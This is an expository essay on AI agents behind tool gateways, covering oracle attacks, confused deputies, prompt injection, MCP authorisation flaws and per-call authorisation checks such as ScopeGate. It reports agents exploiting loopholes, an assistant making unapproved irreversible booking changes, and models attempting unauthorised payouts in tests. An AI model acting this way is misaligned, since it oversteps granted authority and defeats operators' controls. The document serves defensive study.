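# When a guarded tool gateway becomes an oracle for the AI agent it restricts

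## What a tool gateway withholds, and what makes it an oracle

A tool gateway is a service that stands between an AI agent and the outside systems it works on. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by issuing tool calls and reading the results. A tool call is a request, with named arguments, that software outside the model carries out. People who deploy agents often want work done that needs a password, a network connection or a powerful program, but don't want the agent to have these things. They therefore put them behind a gateway, which can allow, refuse or alter each call. However, an agent may be able to combine allowed calls to get what its operators meant to withhold. A gateway with this weakness is an oracle, meaning that its permitted answers or actions give the caller the effect of something the policy withholds.

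The weakness is much older than AI agents. Norm Hardy described a compiler that users could get to overwrite a billing file they had no right to touch. Researchers later extracted secrets from banks' hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that keep keys inside and perform a fixed set of operations with them. They did this by sending commands that the devices accept by design. Agents add a caller that composes its own requests and uses each answer to choose the next one.

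### From the agent to an outside service and back

A language model by itself produces text. Anthropic's developer page *How tool use works* explains how that text leads to action. The developer specifies the available operations and their inputs, the model outputs a structured request for one of them, and other software runs the operation and returns the result. Suppose a company has an agent that answers suppliers' questions about unpaid invoices, and an outside accounting service stores the invoices.

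The application that hosts the agent sends the model a supplier's question and a list of tools, including one that looks up an invoice by its number. The model's output names that tool and gives the argument, invoice 4471. The application extracts both and puts them into a message for the gateway. Many deployments format this message with the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, calls the protocol the de facto standard and describes much the same process: a client library turns the model's request into a protocol message, a server matches the message to a registered tool, the tool does the work, and the result returns by the same route.

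The gateway checks the tool and argument against its rules. If they pass, it adds the company's key for the accounting service and forwards the request. The accounting service authenticates the request as the company's and returns the invoice record. The gateway logs the exchange, may remove fields the agent doesn't need, and returns the rest to the application, which adds it to the model's input. The model then either makes another call, which repeats the cycle, or writes its reply to the supplier.

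A gateway that adds keys in this way is a credential broker. It holds secrets and attaches them to the agent's requests, so the agent never receives them. The same program often does other jobs. Anthropic's guide to deploying agents securely describes a single proxy, outside the agent's environment, that adds credentials, keeps a list of permitted destinations and logs the traffic.

Such a proxy would achieve little if the agent could bypass it, so the agent is kept in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses it can reach. In one configuration in Anthropic's guide, the agent runs in a container with no network, and its only way out is a socket that leads to the proxy. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) pictures protection as an impenetrable wall around each object, which here is the sandbox,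 with a door and a guard, here the gateway, who has some way of knowing who may pass.

A monitor inspects an agent's actions and can allow, block or report them. A sandbox makes some actions impossible, even if someone would approve them. For example, in its default mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, requires approval for commands it recognises as deleting the working directory, even if another rule would have allowed them. Anthropic calls this a permission gate, not a sandbox, and refers readers to file-system controls if they want to control what the agent can write.

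The protocol itself provides little of this, so the operator's own gateway has to do the withholding. The current text of the Model Context Protocol (2026) does let a server vary its tool list according to each request's authorisation, so a gateway can withhold a tool by leaving it off the list. But the NSA points out that the protocol leaves access control to whoever builds the system, and that many builders omit authentication entirely.

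### Possession, use and effect

An operator who keeps the accounting key behind a broker may want to deny the agent possession of the key, its use, or the effect of its use. Denying possession doesn't guarantee the other two, though it is easy to assume it does.

Possessing a secret means having the string of characters itself. Anyone who possesses a key can copy it, pass it on, use it from another machine and keep using it after the task is over, and the gateway's log won't record any of this. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies in five countries, warns that attackers steal agents' keys and tokens when organisations keep them static, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. If a broker holds the key instead, a thief can't steal it from the agent's environment, which is a real gain but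 the only one that withholding possession provides by itself.

A caller uses a secret when it has operations performed with it. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes analyses of attacks, describes encryption and decryption oracles as interfaces that let a caller encrypt or decrypt more or less arbitrary data without knowing the key, or perhaps even the algorithm. A caller that wants to read one message can do so as well with a decryption oracle as with the key.

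The effect is what the use brings about, such as a message read, a payment made or a record changed. Operators usually care about this most, because a key is worth protecting only for what it can do. A caller can sometimes get the effect from a service that offers it neither the key nor the operation. MITRE's *Padding Oracle Crypto Attack*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack patterns, describes a server that decrypts the data it receives and reveals only whether the padding was valid. Padding is the filler that brings a message up to a full block. By submitting altered versions of a message and noting which ones produce an error, a caller can work out the plaintext without the server ever returning a decrypted byte. This takes an average of 128 calls per byte, or about 2,000 calls for sixteen bytes.

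The same distinctions apply to things other than keys.

| Withheld thing | Possession | Use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting key | Holding the key's characters | Having a request sent under the key | An invoice marked as paid |
| Network route | A direct connection to the address | Having another service contact the address | Data arriving at the address |
| Powerful program | A copy the agent can run | A service that runs it on request | The files the program deletes |

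The middle row is the easiest for operators to overlook, because a network rule seems to settle where data can go. Anthropic's guide warns that an agent with broad credentials for an allowed domain might use that domain to trigger further network requests or send data out, and advises operators to make sure it cannot.

### Permission and authority

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission from authority, and this distinction fits the situation best. Permission is what a program may do to the objects it can access directly. Authority covers all the effects it may cause, whether directly or through permitted dealings with other programs. In the paper's example, Alice has permission to read a system file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, though nobody has broken a rule. His authority results from Alice's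 permissions to read the file and to talk to him, together with her choice to pass the text along.

An agent behind a gateway is in Bob's position, and the gateway is in Alice's. The agent's permissions are a short list of perhaps a dozen tools. Its authority is everything the gateway and the systems behind it will do when the agent calls those tools, and nobody can work that out from the list.

Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to set a limit on the agent's authority. An analyst can look only at who may reach what, and assume the worst about how each program behaves. The resulting bound is safe but often useless, because if the gateway might do anything it is able to do, the agent potentially has all of the gateway's authority, and the analysis can only return "no" or "maybe". Or the analyst can take into account how the gateway actually behaves, and obtain a tighter bound. They complain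 that thirty years of formal work on security had used only the first method, and so had "proved" impossible several policies that small, tractable guard programs enforce in practice. A guard can therefore limit what a program of any complexity achieves through it, but the limit is only as good as the analysis of the guard's behaviour.

Miller and Shapiro show how far permission and authority can differ with two Unix commands that produce the same result on disk. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program receives two file names. Because those names could refer to any of the user's files, `cp` must be able to read and write every file that the user can. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens the two files first and passes them to `cat` already open. Although `cat` today also runs with all the user's rights, it could do its job with access to only those two files. They add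 that the familiar advice to give every program the least privilege can mean either least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. An operator who trims an agent's tool list has followed the advice only in the sense of least permission.

### What the guard checks

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection. The most relevant to gateways is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and the rule applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal running. Designers should also be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. The component that checks every access is called a reference monitor. Portland State University's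 course page *Access Control and Authorization* still teaches complete mediation as the defining property of a reference monitor, and includes the warning about remembered decisions.

The six agencies repeated that warning for agents. In one of their scenarios, an agent sorts customer-support tickets and fetches account details, and the organisation grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses. The agent keeps relying on its stored approvals, and the attacker reaches account-management functions that should have needed a fresh check each time. The remedy is per-call authorisation, which checks whether each call is allowed with its actual argument values.

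A gateway needs complete mediation, but this does not stop it from becoming an oracle, because complete mediation applies to each access separately. A guard that examines every call and judges each one correctly by its rules may still pass a series of calls whose combined result the operator would have refused. Saltzer and Schroeder were aware of this gap. They concentrate on direct access, such as a program loading a value from memory, and contrast it with indirect access, such as a program asking a database for the average of numbers it supposedly may not see. They found no conceptual reason to separate the two cases, only a difference in mechanism, and called the separation perhaps the chief defect of their approach. They assigned indirect access to protected subsystems, collections of programs that alone can touch certain data and that outsiders can call only at fixed entry points. A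 tool gateway is effectively a protected subsystem.

### The definition

By the 1990s, cryptographers were using the word "oracle" for a service misused in this way. Anderson and Needham's *Robustness principles for public key protocols* (1995) has a section called "Spot the Oracle", which ends with the rule that anyone who signs or decrypts data should never let an opponent use them as an oracle. The section conveys the term through examples without defining it, but an exact definition helps when discussing gateways.

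The service behind an interface is an oracle, relative to a policy, if an agent can make a sequence of calls, each permitted by the interface, that either brings about an effect the policy forbids or gives the agent information equivalent to what the policy withholds. The agent may choose each call in light of the earlier answers.

Information is equivalent to the withheld thing if it serves the purpose for which the agent would have needed that thing. The plaintext of a message is equivalent to the decryption key for someone who wants to read only that message, but not for someone who wants to read them all. The definition has to include equivalent information because a guard can block access to a file but can't stop an agent from working out a number. Miller and Shapiro observe that access to data is limited by knowledge, not permission, so a program that can figure out which integer it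 wants can have it, whether that integer is 3 or somebody's private key. Each answer that narrows the possibilities therefore partly discloses the key, regardless of the access rules for the key itself.

Two qualifications keep the definition from being too broad. First, the agent must be able to complete the sequence of calls in practice. A program can easily make two thousand calls, but a sequence longer than the service will ever have time to answer is no threat. Second, the agent must need the service to bring about the effect. If it could do so without the service, the operator has a problem elsewhere.

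One of Anderson and Needham's examples includes all the parts. A scheme known as TMN lets two users with little computing power, such as smartcards, agree on a shared key with the help of a server. Alice picks a random number r_A, cubes it modulo a large number N, and sends the cube to the server. Bob does the same with r_B. Only the server can factor N, so only it can take cube roots. It recovers both numbers, combines them with the bitwise operation XOR, and sends the result to Alice, who removes r_A and is left with r_B as the shared key. Gustavus Simmons found that an attacker, Charlie, who has seen Bob's cube in transit can multiply it by the cube of his own number r_C and submit the product as if it were a fresh contribution. David, a confederate, submits the cube of r_D. The server takes the cube roots as usual and returns r_B·r_C combined with r_D. Charlie knows r_D and r_C, so he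 can remove both and recover Bob's secret, r_B.

Here F contains "an outsider learns r_B" and C contains any pair of numbers that two users submit. Every message had the expected form. The server performed its one operation correctly and never revealed its factors of N.

With an agent as the caller, nobody needs to have planned the sequence in advance. The six agencies note that agents may chain tools together in sequences that no one anticipated, and Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, list among the problems of agents that plan their own work that individually safe actions can combine into a violation. (Siu and colleagues also use the word "oracle", but for something else: an idealised function that would supply the facts needed to decide whether an action is secure.)

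### Failures that resemble an oracle

An agent can come by something its operators meant to withhold in several other ways, and they call for different repairs.

In a sandbox escape, code gets out of its isolated environment through a flaw in the software that maintains it. Containers, for example, share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with their host machine, and Anthropic's guide notes that a kernel vulnerability could allow an escape. Such a flaw can be patched. An oracle doesn't depend on one, because the forbidden effect would be available even if every component behaved exactly as specified. Miller and Shapiro argued similarly that when a card game searches its user's email, the operating system is working as specified, and the flaw lies in the specification's whole approach to access.

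Anyone who steals a key can bypass the gateway until the operator cancels that key and issues another. Replacing the key doesn't help when the gateway is an oracle, because the gateway will use the new key to make the same calls.

A disabled guard lets through calls that the policy would refuse. Someone may have switched it off, or it may be approving calls based on an outdated decision, as in the support-ticket scenario. Restoring the check stops these calls, but it would not stop an oracle's calls, which would pass the check.

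A covert channel carries information by a means that nobody intended for communication. Anderson and Needham give the example of the US digital signature standard, in which 160 of a signature's 320 bits provide the security and the other 160 can carry hidden messages, so a signer can smuggle data out inside a valid signature. Miller and Shapiro leave such channels out of their analysis and deal only with overt causation. The definition of an oracle does the same, since an oracle's answers arrive openly, as ordinary replies to ordinary calls. The distinction is not always clear, because a caller may learn something from how long a reply takes as well as from what it contains, and a designer who has to keep a value secret must consider both.

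Prompt injection is text that redirects a model. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies it by the attacker's position. In direct injection the attacker controls part of the user input, while in indirect injection the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the agent later retrieves. Siu and colleagues think common definitions are too broad because they count any instruction found in data, even though a user may legitimately ask an agent to follow the steps in a file. They define an indirect injection as occurring only if the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. They define a direct injection as a prompt from an authorised user that conflicts with higher-priority instructions, such as the operator's.

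Injection affects what an agent attempts, while an oracle affects what those attempts can achieve. Either can exist without the other. An attacker may control an agent whose gateway gives it no way to obtain anything forbidden. A faithful agent may also find an oracle during ordinary work, because, according to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, agents tend to find shortcuts and loopholes that achieve a goal while defeating its intention. The combination is worse than either alone, because an outsider who controls one web page can then steer an agent that is already able to obtain the withheld effect, even though no password has leaked.

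### Three services put to the test

A password checker answers yes or no to each guess, and the policy withholds the password itself. Saltzer and Schroeder calculated that there are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible four-letter passwords. They thought this might be adequate against someone typing guesses at a terminal but only a minor barrier to a computer trying a million a second, which would exhaust the list in under half a second. A checker that accepts unlimited guesses is thus an oracle for short passwords, even though each answer is one it is meant to give. A checker that locks permanently after five wrong guesses leaves the caller about one chance in 91,000. The two designs give the same answers and differ only in which sequences of calls the interface permits, which is the difference the definition depends on.

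The case is less simple for a service that holds a company's software-signing key and signs files the agent submits. If the policy is only that the agent must never hold the key, the service complies no matter how many files it signs. If the policy is that the company's signature may appear only on code a person has reviewed, a service that does not check for a review is an oracle from the first call. Most operators would say they meant the second policy, but many systems enforce the first.

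Restricting what the service signs may not be enough, as Anderson and Needham show. In RSA, a widely used public-key method, signing and decrypting are the same mathematical operation, so a server that uses one key for both can produce a signature when asked to decrypt a message. They found this fault in a protocol by Woo and Lam, where a central server decrypts a number that arrives encrypted under its own public key. If the server signs with the same key, others can impersonate it. RSA also preserves multiplication, so if a service signs raw numbers, the product of two signatures is a valid signature on the product of the two messages. A caller with two harmless signatures can then make a third on a message the service never received. Anderson and Needham recommend two measures, neither of which restricts who may call the service: using separate keys for separate purposes, and hashing data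 before signing it, which destroys the arithmetic relation.

The third service is a search tool that reads closed files and returns summaries of them. Whether it is an oracle depends on what "closed" means. If the agent must not have the text of the files, a tool that returns three sentences on each file complies with the policy, unless the agent can ask enough narrow questions to piece the text together from the summaries. If the agent must not learn a particular fact, such as the price in a draft contract, a single summary may reveal it, and a better summary is more likely to do so. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a numerical version, in which callers can get averages from a salary file but no individual figures, and raise the concern that callers might work out the individual figures statistically. The concern is well founded, because if ten employees earn 50,000 on average and nine of them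 average 48,000, the tenth must earn 68,000.

Summaries are also used to protect the agent from hostile text, which is a separate purpose from withholding information from it. Claude Code, for example, summarises web search results before they reach the model to reduce the risk that hostile text in a page will redirect it.

### Is every useful service an oracle?

A sceptic could reply that the definition is too broad. A search tool gives the agent facts it lacked, and a payment tool moves money that the agent cannot move alone. Every gateway worth building gives its caller authority beyond the caller's own permissions, so the definition would make all of them oracles and the term would not distinguish one from another.

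Whether a tool is an oracle depends on the policy as well as the tool. Suppose a payment tool settles approved invoices of up to 500 dollars. When the agent pays an invoice for 400, it moves money it could not have moved directly, but the tool is working as designed because the operator meant to allow such payments. Now suppose the agent settles a bill for 2,000 in four instalments. If the policy limits only the size of each payment, the agent has complied. If it limits what the agent may spend on a supplier without a person's consent, the tool is an oracle for larger payments, even though the calls are the same. Siu and colleagues reach a parallel conclusion about single actions. They treat security as a relation between an action and its context, so the same command to delete a file can be routine tidying or sabotage.

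This answers the objection, but it requires the policy to name effects independently of the interface. An operator whose only policy is the list of permitted calls cannot have an oracle, because whatever those calls produce is allowed by definition. That operator also has no way to describe what went wrong when something does. In practice, rules about effects are harder to write than rules about calls, and they often exist only as unstated assumptions. Jason Coombs, a computer-forensics specialist, wrote in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's* that defences against oracle attacks are always easy and that the difficulty lies in seeing that an attack is possible. He seems right about the difficulty of seeing an attack, but too optimistic about defences in a case like the search tool, where the answers that disclose the price of the contract are the same answers that make the tool useful.

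The distinction affects which fix is needed, as an incident from 2026 shows. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system. The assistant booked classes beyond the permitted window and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The gym evidently had a policy against an effect, booking outside that window, but the Directorate's notice does not specify how the assistant got round it. If the system accepted early bookings from anyone who sent the request in the right form, the booking interface was an oracle for early bookings, and the gym needs to enforce the window on the server. If the assistant instead exploited a programming fault, the gym needs to fix that fault.

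## The confused deputy: whose authority does the gateway use?

A gateway acts on an agent's requests, but it also has its own authority, such as the company's key to the accounting service. If it uses that authority when it should use only the agent's, the agent can do something the operator meant to prevent. This failure takes its name from Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

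### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff had also altered the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used, and it wrote these to (SYSX)STAT, a file in its own directory. So that it could do this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in SYSX no matter who was running it.

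Tymshare kept its billing information in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler sent the operating system a request to open the file for writing. Because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, the operating system opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing information, and Tymshare lost it.

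Every component worked as specified. The compiler wrote to the file that the customer named, and the operating system applied its rule about licences. Hardy argues that the code for debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when somebody else granted the licence. To see the danger in time, that person would have had to check every case in which the compiler wrote a file. The compiler had become an oracle that a customer could use to overwrite a file in SYSX with a single call.

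### The repairs

Hardy goes through several checks that could be added to the compiler and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's current directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name that begins with SYSX, but the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL would protect just one of several sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

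Tymshare could also change the operating system's rules for opening files, and over the years it did. Each new clause that allowed access opened security holes in previously secure programs, and each new restriction broke programs that had worked. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

The most promising repair was a new system call to "switch hats". With it, the compiler could state which of its two authorities it was using. It would open the statistics file under its licence and the debugging file under the customer's authority, so a customer's request to write debugging output to (SYSX)BILL would fail. This worked for the compiler, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had other kinds of authority besides access to files. Nobody saw an obvious way to generalise the call, and it required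 changes throughout the system. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, unforgeable references that both name an object and authorise its use.

### Three conditions

According to Hardy, the compiler fails because it "serves two masters" and cannot keep their authority apart. This failure occurs when a program has authority from two sources, the caller chooses the name of the object the program will act on, and the program cannot specify which authority to use for that name.

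Let U be the set of files the customer may write, and L the set that the compiler's licence covers. The operating system let the compiler write any file in either set. The right test was membership in U for debugging output and in L for statistics. The harm was therefore possible for exactly the files in L but not in U, such as (SYSX)BILL. Requiring a file to be in both sets would have protected the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from doing its job, because customers' own files were outside L and the statistics file was outside U.

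Security researchers call the compiler's licence ambient authority, meaning that a program exercises it by naming an object, without stating which of its rights it is using. A definition of the confused deputy that leaves out the third condition covers too much. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes between programs, says that a confused deputy occurs when a user lacks some privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. The paper applies this definition to the overwriting of (SYSX)BILL. But whenever a customer ran the compiler, it also wrote to (SYSX)STAT, which the customer had no right to access. Those writes meet all four parts of the definition, even though the licence was granted to allow them. Under this definition, every credential broker is a confused deputy each time a call succeeds.

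Cross-site request forgery, an attack on websites, meets all three conditions. Many sites recognise a logged-in user by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and returns with each request. Suppose someone logs in to a bank, then opens a page on an unrelated site that makes the browser send the bank a payment order. The browser attaches the bank's cookie, so the order appears to come from the customer. The browser is working for both the user and the page's author. The page's author chose the address, and the browser attaches the cookie based on that address, regardless of who wrote the request. Banks can defend themselves by putting an unpredictable value in their forms and refusing orders that lack it. Other sites can't read the value, so its presence shows that the order came from the bank's own page.

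A cloud service that acts for many customers can become a confused deputy too. Suppose a service reports on companies' spending, and each customer has allowed it to read an account with a cloud provider. If customer A enters customer B's account number, the service is authorized to read that account, so the request looks legitimate to the provider. The service has as many sources of authority as it has customers, a situation that Tymshare's two hats could not handle. A common remedy is for the service to assign each customer an identifier and send it with every request it makes for that customer. B instructs the provider to refuse requests without B's identifier. A can still enter B's account number, but the request then carries A's identifier and fails. If the service instead looked up the account number in its own records, A could not supply B's number and the confusion would not arise.

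Many oracles are not confused deputies. The password checker that accepts unlimited guesses, for example, has only one authority and uses it as intended. Correcting whose authority a gateway uses will not fix this kind of oracle.

### When the agent is the deputy, and when the gateway is

Writers on AI agents use Hardy's term for two arrangements, often without separating them. In the first, the agent itself is the deputy. It reads text that someone else wrote and uses its authority as the text directs. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, defines a confused deputy only in this way, as an agent manipulated by injected content into serving an attacker. Similarly, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy".

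The misleading text can also come from an insider. In Siu and colleagues' definition, a logged-in user asks an agent for something that the agent may access but the user may not. In their example, an employee asks to see everyone's salary, and an agent with access to the personnel database complies. They distinguish this from indirect prompt injection.

In the second arrangement, the gateway is the deputy and the agent is the caller. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent that lacks a permission sends a request to another agent that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. If a gateway takes the second agent's place, this becomes the problem that concerns an operator who withholds a key or a tool, regardless of why the agent made the call.

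The two arrangements need different repairs, and the gateway is much more likely to be fixable. The Record, a security news site, reported the British agency's view that the traditional ways of fixing a confused deputy don't apply to language models. A model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no inherent separation between them, so it can't reliably tell apart the two parties it serves. A gateway is ordinary software, so it can hold the caller's identity, the argument and the credential in separate variables, and its programmer can write a rule that relates them.

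The security company Quarkslab demonstrated this with a mock medical assistant. A patient logs in and asks questions, and the model can call a tool that fetches any patient's history by patient number. With a basic system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model), a patient could get someone else's records by asking for them. Quarkslab then added an instruction that the model could access only the logged-in patient's records. The direct request failed, but an instruction hidden in an uploaded document still got the records out. Quarkslab then changed the tool to compare the requested number with the patient's login session, which blocked the hidden instruction even with the original, weaker prompt. An even shorter fix removed the patient number from the tool's arguments and took it from the session, so the model could no longer request another patient's records.

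The same thing could happen with the agent that answers suppliers' questions about invoices. Its gateway holds a key that opens every invoice. If one supplier asks about another's invoice and the agent passes on the number, a gateway that checks only whether the agent may look up invoices will return the invoice. The accounting service can't catch the mistake, because the request carries only the company's key. The gateway can if it takes the supplier's identity from the login rather than from the model, which could be wrong or misled.

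Repairing the gateway doesn't protect a caller from an agent that misuses the caller's own rights. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, therefore recommends checking two records at each call. The first traces who delegated authority to whom, which determines what authority is available. The second traces where the content that prompted the call came from, which determines whether that content was entitled to prompt it. Gateways can often keep the first record reliably, but the second requires knowing which text influenced the model, and Siu and colleagues treat that as something real systems can only approximate.

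### The rules of the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol has two rules on this subject. Both concern OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program act on someone's account without knowing the password. The user approves the program at an authorisation server, which then issues the program a token. The token is a string of characters that the program presents with its requests.

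The first rule applies to a proxy, a server that connects many client programs to an outside service. The proxy often uses one fixed identifier with that service, whichever client made the request. The Model Context Protocol (2025) requires such a proxy to get the user's separate consent for each automatically registered client before sending the user to the outside authorisation server.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains what happens otherwise. A user approves the proxy once, and the outside authorisation server records this in a browser cookie. An attacker then registers their own client with the proxy and gets the user to follow a link. The outside server recognises the proxy's identifier and the cookie, and skips the consent screen. The proxy sends the resulting authorisation code to the attacker's client, which can exchange it for access to the user's account.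 Hardy's three conditions are all present. The proxy acts for both clients, the attacker's client supplied the address to which the code was sent, and the outside server could not tell the clients apart because the proxy's identifier was fixed. Asking the user to consent to each client separately makes that distinction. The current protocol deprecates this automatic registration but retains it for older systems, so the danger remains.

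The second rule bans token passthrough. A server must accept only tokens issued for it and must not forward a client's token to another service. To call another service, it must use a separate token from that service's authorisation server.

A gateway can comply with this ban and still follow Hardy's advice by using a separate token for each user, which keeps the users' authority apart. Forwarding the caller's token is riskier, even though it appears to let the gateway act on the caller's authority. The service that receives the token may accept it as if the gateway had checked it, or treat it as the gateway's own. The service's logs may then attribute requests to the wrong party, and someone with a stolen token can use the gateway as a relay. Separate tokens avoid these problems. A single powerful token for everyone also complies with the ban, but it leaves the gateway in the position of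 Hardy's compiler.

Neither rule decides whether a particular invoice number or payout account is acceptable, and the protocol makes its authorisation mechanism optional. The question of names has also become more pressing since the protocol moved to a stateless core in July 2026 (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026). A server that must remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping cart, now issues an identifier for it, which the agent returns as an ordinary argument. The protocol's security guide warns that a caller might obtain or guess an identifier issued to another user. It forbids servers from treating possession of an identifier as proof of identity, and recommends storing each one with the user it belongs to.

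Many servers don't distinguish between their callers. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) analysed the code of 6,137 servers for the protocol and classed 2,846 (46.4%) as insecure. Some of these never checked authorisation, and others checked it once and reused the result for every later call, whoever made it. For example, some servers logged in to Slack or Amazon's cloud with a powerful credential at start-up, then used it for anyone who could reach them. The paper's breakdown by category lists 2,554 servers as secure and leaves 737 in neither group, so about 53% of the classified servers were insecure.

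That figure probably overstates how many servers are dangerous. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker can send the server requests, but a server that only one person can reach acts for only that person. Around 85% of the projects had 50 or fewer stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, so many may have few users. Better-known projects were no more secure, however. Of the classified servers with more than a thousand stars, 35% were secure, compared with 48% of those with the fewest.

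### Do agent frameworks check each call?

Most developers get the code that carries out a model's tool calls from a framework, a library of ready-made parts for building agents. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) audited three of these frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit asked whether, after the model produces a call and before the call takes effect, the framework uses fixed rules to check the actual argument values against a policy, and refuses the call if the check fails. This is per-call authorisation, as opposed to deciding in advance which tools an agent may use.

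By default, none of the three does this, though all let developers choose the available tools. LangChain finds the tool the model named, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. Developers can add a step where a person approves calls. LlamaIndex likewise confirms that the tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and works with keys that Stripe restricts to certain operations. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer or payment the model specifies. Checking the form of an argument can catch an incomplete account number, but not a well-formed one that belongs to a thief.

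Mellafe Zuvic read public source code at fixed versions and tested no live service. The audit doesn't cover any checks Stripe may make on its own servers. Its finding applies to the frameworks as shipped, and many products built on them may well add their own checks.

The paper also presents ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools and applies five checks to each call.

| Check | ScopeGate refuses the call if |
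|---|---|
| Scope | The operator's policy doesn't list the tool |
| Authorisation | A restricted argument, such as a payout account, has a value the operator hasn't approved |
| Money ceiling | The amount of a payment or refund isn't an ordinary number between zero and the tool's limit |
| Idempotency | The tool requires a key for recognising repeats of the same request, and there is none |
| Default deny | The call hasn't passed every other check, or a check produces an error |

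No language model takes part in the decision. The policy must also come from the operator and never, even indirectly, from a model's output. Otherwise, text that can corrupt the call could also corrupt the policy.

In the main demonstration, a fixed model output contained a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change in a simulated payment system, and ScopeGate refused the same call. ScopeGate also refused all 48 calls in a prepared set of attempts to get past it. Mellafe Zuvic then had another model, GLM-5.2, try for 40 rounds, giving it the reason for each refusal. GLM-5.2 made 29 unauthorised attempts, and all of them failed. In a payment test, the model Latam-GPT attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate stopped every one. ScopeGate refused none of ten harmless calls.

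These results support the claim that a simple, fixed check stops calls its policy plainly forbids, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would work in a real business. Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the gate and the tests, and presents the zeros as limited to those tests and that number of attempts, not as proof that the gate can't be bypassed. The tests also included only ten harmless calls, and a gate that wrongly refused one harmless call in ten would still have about a one in three chance of allowing all ten. In a company that adds new suppliers every week, most wrong refusals would probably come from an out-of-date list of approved accounts, which the tests did not examine.

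The published algorithm has other limits that matter for a gateway. It blocks tools that the policy doesn't mention but leaves unmentioned arguments unrestricted, so the operator has to know in advance which arguments are sensitive. Its list of approved values is also the same for every caller. If a gateway serves a hundred merchants and the list contains all their accounts, one merchant's agent can name another's account and the call will pass. To prevent this, the operator would need to load a separate policy for each merchant's conversations. The algorithm also checks each call separately and keeps no running total. Surapani and colleagues found the same gap across the field, and they count limiting the combined effect of several calls among the main unsolved problems.

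### Framework or integrator?

The frameworks' developers can reasonably reply to the audit that authorisation is the job of the integrator, the company that builds a product with their code. Mellafe Zuvic grants much of this, describing the defaults as documented design choices that leave the checking to the integrator, and doesn't report them as software vulnerabilities. Huang and colleagues likewise blame the people who write servers, not the protocol specification.

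Hardy's story supports the reply up to a point. The compiler's programmers could not have checked for SYSX, because the name didn't exist yet, and a framework's developers can't know which accounts a future customer will be allowed to pay. Tymshare's code became wrong when someone granted a licence. An integrator who connects a live payment key to a refund tool does much the same thing. The integrator has to write the policy, because no one else knows what the key is for.

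The frameworks are right about who must write the rules, but that doesn't justify running tools by default when there are none. The survey of servers suggests that checks get left out when they depend entirely on someone remembering to add them. Since the framework's code handles every call, it could refuse to move money or change records until the integrator had supplied a rule, even one that allowed everything. Some integrators would allow everything just to get a demonstration working, but a reviewer could still find that rule in a file and question it. At Tymshare, nothing showed the danger until somebody lost the billing records.

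The dispute changes little for a gateway operator. The operator granted the licence by putting the key in the gateway, and the gateway has to check each call whether or not the framework has done so.

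## Permitted commands in unplanned sequences: attacks on hardware security modules

Even if a gateway checks every call and uses the right party's authority each time, a series of calls can still expose what it protects. The best-documented cases involve the hardware security modules (HSMs) that banks use to protect customers' PINs. In the early 2000s, researchers found that sequences as short as two commands could reveal PINs and keys.

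### What the bank's programmers must not learn

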